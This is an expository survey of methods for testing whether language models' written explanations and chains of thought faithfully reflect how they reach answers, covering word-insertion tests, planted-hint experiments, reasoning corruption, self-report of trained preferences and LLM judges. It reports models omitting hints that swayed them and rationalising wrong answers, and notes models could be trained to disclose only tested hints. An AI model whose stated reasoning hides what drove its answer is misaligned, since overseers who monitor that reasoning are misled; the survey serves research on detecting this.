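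Which kind of faithfulness can be tested depends on whether the model writes its explanation before or after its answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness, which means that the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, from causal faithfulness, which also requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning. An explanation written after the answer can have only explanatory faithfulness, because it comes too late to affect the answer.

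### What readers can judge

People reading a fluent explanation tend to judge whether its argument is good, which is a question of plausibility. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, chose not to ask people to evaluate chains of thought. They argue that such evaluation "may be methodologically flawed" because it assumes people can tell whether the text matches the model's internal process, and nobody can yet trace how billions of parameters combine to produce an answer. Jacovi and Goldberg made the same objection, but it is more pressing for chains of thought, because a page of reasoning looks much more like the record of a process than a heatmap does.

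People can still notice some failures without knowing anything about the network. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a model had to choose a good strategy for improving health. It chose "a spa trip", but wrote that the benefits of a spa trip might not amount to better health in general. This reasoning counts against the answer, so it can't be a full account of why the model chose it. The absence of a contradiction is much weaker evidence, since an invented justification can also be consistent.

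Readers can also predict what the model will do next, as in simulatability tests, or check whether a text mentions a particular word. Several of the automatic tests depend on this kind of word check.

### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, change the input and check whether the explanation keeps up. A program inserts one or more words into a text and runs the model again. If the answer changes, the insertion made a difference, so the new explanation should mention it. In symbols,

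$$\text{if } f(x') \neq f(x) \ \text{ and } \ W \cap e(x') = \varnothing, \ \text{ then } e(x') \text{ is unfaithful}$$

Here x is the original text, x′ is the text with the inserted words W, f is the model's answer and e is its explanation. In principle, a paraphrase of an inserted word counts as a mention. The program searches only for the exact words, but one of the researchers read 800 explanations and found no paraphrases.

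In one of their cases, the task is to classify whether "A tall person in a suit" follows from a sentence about a man in a black suit playing an instrument. The model outputs "neutral" with the explanation "Not all men are tall." The program then changes the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit". The answer becomes "contradiction", presumably because the suit in the first sentence is black, but the new explanation is "A man is not a tall person." This explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue".

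Atanasova and colleagues tested four systems built from T5. The systems differed in whether one network produced both the answer and the explanation, and in whether the explanation was written for a given answer. For each text, a trained editor tried four insertions at each of four positions, and a simpler program did the same with random adjectives and adverbs. The table combines the two and gives the lowest and highest figures for the four systems:

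| Task | Texts where an insertion changed the answer | Share of those with an unmentioned insertion | Share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (e-SNLI) | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| Commonsense questions (CoS-E) | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| Which sentence defies common sense? (ComVE) | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

No system was consistently better than the others. The last column shows how often a search found at least one failure. As Atanasova and colleagues stress, this is not an estimate of how often explanations are unfaithful, and a longer search would find more failures. Suppose each insertion had a 3% chance of changing the answer without being mentioned, independently of the rest. Sixteen attempts would then produce at least one failure for 39% of texts, and 32 attempts for 62%. Rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if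 the searches were equally thorough. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), for example, uses 20 insertions per text and has a GPT model write them so that they make sense in context.

### Unchanged answers and empty mentions

If an insertion leaves the answer unchanged, the test can't show whether the explanation is faithful. The model may have ignored the inserted word, or it may have relied heavily on it, for instance if "blue" raised the probability of an answer that was already the most probable. An explanation that omits "blue" would be faithful in the first case and unfaithful in the second. A model whose answers rarely change will also have a low failure rate, however bad its explanations are. *The Probabilities Also Matter* reduces this problem by considering the model's probabilities as well as its final answer.

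A mention doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful either. A model that copied its whole input into every explanation would mention every inserted word and always pass. The explanation "The colour of the suit is irrelevant, but not all men are tall" would also pass, although it denies the influence the test has just shown.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) deals with this by measuring two quantities for each concept in a question: how much the answer changes when the concept changes, and how often the model's explanations imply that the concept affected the answer. Faithfulness is the agreement between the two across all the concepts, so an explanation that cites everything scores lower for citing concepts that had no effect. The method still requires judging what each explanation implies, which is harder than searching for a word.

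An explanation that fails the insertion test may still be true. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an inserted word could shift the model's focus to another part of the text, and that the model could base its answer on that part. An explanation that named that part would then be true but would fail the test. They think such cases are rare, but they did not test this.

Some of their examples are hard to excuse in this way. One system had to choose which of two sentences defies common sense, "Everyone hates paying taxes" or "Nobody hates paying taxes". It chose the first and explained, "Paying taxes is a good thing." When the program changed the second sentence to "Nobody ardently hates paying taxes", the system chose the second sentence and gave exactly the same explanation. Because the explanation was the same for both answers, it can't account for the switch.

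### Turning the explanation into a new input

A second test by Atanasova and colleagues checks whether the stated reason is enough to produce the answer. In one example, the model answered "neutral" and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The program turned this explanation into a new pair of sentences, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat". The model should have answered "neutral" again, but it answered that the second sentence follows from the first, contradicting its own explanation.

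On e-SNLI, the program could build new inputs from only 39% to 45% of the explanations, because it relied on fixed sentence patterns. Between 17% and 24% of these inputs led to a different answer. On ComVE, where the program could use every explanation, 23% to 40% of the new inputs led to a different answer.

Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, had proposed a related test that keeps most of the original input. If a model accepts "The dog is barking at the girl" because "the dog is an animal", it should also accept "The animal is barking at the girl". But mechanical substitution can produce nonsense. The explanation "A tire swing is usually installed outside" would turn "the boy is outside" into "the boy is a tire swing". Sia and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite the sentences, so a failed test could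 come from a bad rewrite instead of a bad explanation.

All these tests compare one output of the model with another. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they never examine the process inside the model. That is fair, but the tests are still useful. If a model generates both the claim that talking implies chatting and the claim that it doesn't, at least one of them misrepresents how the model treats those words. Consistency is much weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a model could be trained to give matching answers and explanations that both omit the real cause.

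### Hints planted in the prompt

Researchers can also plant a cue that could sway the model's answer but would look bad as a reason for it. They ask a multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention the hint. The disclosure rate is the share of these switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. Some answers would change between runs even without a hint, so a careful experiment has to allow for chance switches.

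Turpin and colleagues used this design with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the prompt began with several solved examples whose correct answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. When the cues pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks. According to a review of this work in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), the models rarely mentioned the cue. Instead, they often wrote an argument for the wrong answer.

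Later models write much longer reasoning before they answer, which gives them more opportunity to mention a hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two of these models with six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Even with longer reasoning, both models usually left out the hints they had used. Both are now more than a year old, so these rates may not hold for current models.

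*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) argues that the measured disclosure rate depends on the classifier that decides whether a piece of reasoning acknowledges the hint. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer 30 times. In 10 cases it writes that it is following the hint, in 8 it mentions the hint but claims to have worked out the answer independently, and in 12 it doesn't mention the hint. A strict classifier that counts only the first group would give a disclosure rate of 33%, while one that counts any mention would give 60%. The strict one is closer to the meaning of faithfulness, since in the 8 cases they classify differently, the model denies that the hint influenced it. Sun and colleagues left hint tests out of their experiments because the results are sensitive to the choice of classifier.

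Both classifiers could help someone who monitors a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, because even a dismissive mention of the hint would alert them to it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that distinguishes monitorability, or how useful the reasoning is to such a monitor, from faithfulness. A model can appear faithful but be hard to monitor if its reasoning leaves out important factors, and the extent of this problem varies sharply between model families.

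A hint test has more reliable ground truth than most tests of written explanations, because the researcher knows which cue was added and can see its effect. But it covers only that one cue. A model that always disclosed users' suggestions might never mention that it tends to choose longer answer options. Developers could also train a model to mention the kinds of hints used in tests, and its disclosure rate would then be a poor guide to whether it discloses other influences.

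### Damaging the written reasoning

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the failure in a hint test as a shortcut. In faithful reasoning, information should pass from the prompt to the written reasoning and then to the answer. A hidden hint bypasses the written reasoning and affects the answer directly. Reading the reasoning can't show which route the model took, even if the text contains everything needed to reach the answer. The researcher has to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

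In 2023, Lanham and colleagues introduced four ways to test whether a model depends on the reasoning it writes. A program can cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake and let the model continue from there, replace the reasoning with dots, or paraphrase its beginning. If the model depends on its reasoning, the first three should change the answer, while a paraphrase should not. Sun and colleagues score how much the probability of the original answer falls. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.5 when the reasoning is cut short, the score is 0.4.

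These tests measure causal faithfulness, and they can penalise a true explanation. A model asked how many legs two cats have might write that each cat has four legs and that two fours are eight. It would probably still answer "eight" if the program removed this reasoning, so the reasoning would get a low score. But the model may have done the same calculation internally, and then the text would be a correct description of it. The tests are more informative for problems that the model cannot solve without writing out its reasoning.

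Tutek and colleagues changed the model instead of the text. They trained it to forget the knowledge stated in one reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. This tests more directly what the model relied on, but it can't detect an influence that the reasoning never states, such as a hidden hint.

If all these procedures measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the others. Sun and colleagues tested this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They sampled several chains of thought for each question, scored them with one measure and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring ones. Training on one of Lanham's four measures improved another in 45 of 72 cases on elementary science questions and in 51 of 72 on logic questions. If the measures were unrelated, we would expect about 36 improvements in each set. Training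 on the forgetting test improved the other measures more often, in 47 of 55 cases. But training a model to react to inserted mistakes made it less stable under paraphrase in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because it became more sensitive to changes of any kind.

The average gains were small, at 0.01 to 0.02 on scales that run up to 1, and they may not come from greater faithfulness. Accuracy on the science questions rose in every trained model. If the models also became more confident in their answers, the probability of those answers had more room to fall when the program damaged the reasoning. Sun and colleagues do not claim that any of the measures is valid, and they recommend reporting several together.

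### Asking for preferences that training put there

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created a better answer key by training language models to make decisions in a known way. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats. The two options always differed in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character picked whichever option had the higher total:

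$$\text{value}(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, a_i$$

Here aᵢ is the option's value for attribute i on a common scale, and wᵢ is the character's weight for that attribute. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so common sense would not help in guessing his weights.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. They then had the models make new choices for each character and used a regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learnt the preferences well but not perfectly. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute.

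| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The test compares the models' explanations with the weights they used, not the weights they were meant to learn, so imperfect learning does not invalidate it, as it could in the sepsis experiment. The original models' low scores also rule out lucky guesses. The further training also raised the correlation for decisions for new characters, whose preferences nobody had planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

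The correlations alone don't establish Plunkett and colleagues' conclusion that the models can report detailed, quantitative information about their decisions. If the weights in use were spread as evenly as the intended ones, reports that gave only the correct sign of each weight would have a correlation of about 0.87. If those signs were correct only 81% of the time, the correlation would be 0.54, and at 93% it would be 0.74. On the other hand, the regression estimated each character's weights from only 50 choices, and errors in those estimates would make the reports look less accurate than they were.

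It is also unclear how the models produced their reports. They could not have inferred the weights from their own choices, because they never made a choice and reported weights in the same conversation. But Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models examined their own processing in any sense. They suggest another explanation, that training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth as someone who likes low ceilings. The same training would then have produced both the choices and the description, without the models deriving the description from whatever produces the choices. Later training could make the description inaccurate if it changed the choices but not the description.

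The estimated weights summarise the models' choices, not the process behind them. The experiment therefore shows that a model can describe its own tendencies with some accuracy when asked about specific attributes. It doesn't show whether a model will volunteer the factors behind an answer, which hint tests measure.

### Tests of the tests

Chan and colleagues measured the diagnosticity of deletion scores by comparing reasonable explanations with random ones. That comparison wouldn't work for written explanations, because random text is obviously not an explanation. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) instead edit a model's knowledge to produce two versions that give the same answer for different reasons. One version encodes the false claim that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether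 she is a singer. "Rihanna is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation of the first version's answer and an unfaithful explanation of the second's.

A metric's diagnosticity is again the share of pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score:

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|} \sum_{(u,v) \in Z} \mathbb{1}\left[F(u) > F(v)\right]$$

where F is the metric, Z is the set of pairs, u is the faithful explanation and v the unfaithful one. Choosing at random would give 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on four tasks with two models. In each cell of this table, the first score is for Qwen 2.5 7B and the second for Gemma 2 9B:

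| Metric | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Insert a mistake | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
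| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Insert a word in the input | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

CC-SHAP, by Parcalabescu and Frank, scores how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then measures how similar the two sets of scores are. The table gives its results for chains of thought.

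The paraphrase test was the most dependable metric. It scored slightly above 0.5 in all eight cells, but the difference was significant in only five. On fact checking, replacing the reasoning with dots looked excellent for Qwen but was much worse than chance for Gemma. No metric did significantly better than chance on questions that require several steps, where a user would most want to know whether the reasoning is real.

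A score of 0.00 in the last row means that the insertion test never rated the faithful explanation higher, not that it rated the unfaithful one higher. The formula counts a tie as a failure, and ties are likely because the test gives only a pass or a fail, so both explanations will often get the same result. Pass-or-fail scoring has the same effect on metrics that did well in the table. When Zaman and Srivastava used a pass-or-fail version of the test with dots, Qwen's score on fact checking dropped from 0.82 to 0.01. A metric with so many ties can't rank two explanations, but its failures may still be informative, like the unmentioned "blue".

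The answer key in this experiment is reliable only if the edits worked. To check them, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other. It nearly always did for fact checking, but less than half the time for analogies, probably because those edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. CC-SHAP's scores of 0.32 and 0.94 on the analogy task are therefore hard to interpret, since even a perfect metric would score badly wherever the edit had failed.

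Researchers can also obtain unfaithful reasoning by asking models for it. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) had only 340 chains of thought that people had marked as unfaithful, a small number for training a detector. It therefore asked seven open models either to solve a mathematics problem or to justify a given answer, and kept only solutions that reached the same correct answer. A detector that used the model's internal activity could tell the two kinds of solution apart in all seven models. For five of them, a detector that used only surface features of the text did little better than chance, which supports the view that readers can't see the difference.

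However, a model that has been told the answer may still work through the problem as it writes. Its written reasoning would then be faithful, although the researchers would have labelled it unfaithful. The detector may therefore detect whether the model already had the answer, which is related to unfaithfulness but not the same. The weaker results for models trained on the output of a reasoning model might mean that these models solve the problem whether or not they are told the answer.

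Disagreement between metrics also has practical effects. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, used two faithfulness metrics to choose which of a model's explanations to include as examples in later prompts. The metrics often disagreed, so the choice of metric changed which examples were included and how accurately the model answered new questions. On average, choosing the explanations with the best faithfulness scores improved accuracy only slightly.

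### Language models as judges

Reading thousands of explanations is slow, so researchers increasingly give the job to another language model. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) did this in *NOTAI.AI* for a system that detects machine-written text. The detector combines 22 features, such as average word length and how predictable the sentences are. TreeSHAP, a standard method, computes how much each feature contributed to the decision, and the language model Gemma turns the largest contributions into a short explanation. Gemma is therefore describing another model's decision using a list of relevance scores, which a model explaining its own answer doesn't have.

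Two judges, a smaller Gemma model and a Qwen model, checked 500 explanations against the same scores. One criterion was whether the explanation gave the right direction for each feature, towards "AI" or towards "human". Gemma passed 98.8% of the explanations on this criterion and Qwen passed 95.4%. They gave the same verdict 94.9% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.13. The reported figures correspond to these counts for the 454 explanations that both judged:

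| | Qwen: pass | Qwen: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma: pass** | 429 | 19 |
| **Gemma: fail** | 4 | 2 |

Kappa compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, if each judge handed out the same number of passes and fails at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.9493 - 0.9418}{1 - 0.9418} \approx 0.13$$

Two judges who pass nearly everything will agree nearly all the time, even if neither reads the text. Here chance alone would produce 94.2% agreement, which leaves little room for agreement above chance. Of the 25 explanations that at least one judge failed, both judges failed only two.

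A low kappa doesn't prove that the explanations were bad. An ordinary program compared them with the scores and found no errors of direction, so most of the judges' fails may have been false alarms. If so, the experiment contained almost no real errors and can't show whether the judges would catch one. A better test would be to reverse the direction of a feature in some of the explanations and count how many of these errors each judge noticed. Qwen rated 94.5% of the explanations faithful overall, but that figure leaves out 46 replies that the researchers' software could not read. Counting those replies as fails would lower it to about 86%.

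The judges compared the text with the TreeSHAP scores and never examined the detector, so even perfect judges would have checked only the step from scores to text. If the scores misrepresented how the detector used a feature, an explanation that repeated the mistake would pass, and one that corrected it would fail. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues are clear that they measure fidelity to the supplied evidence. They also report that the scores add up almost exactly to the detector's output, but as with SHAP in general, a correct total doesn't show that each feature received the right share.
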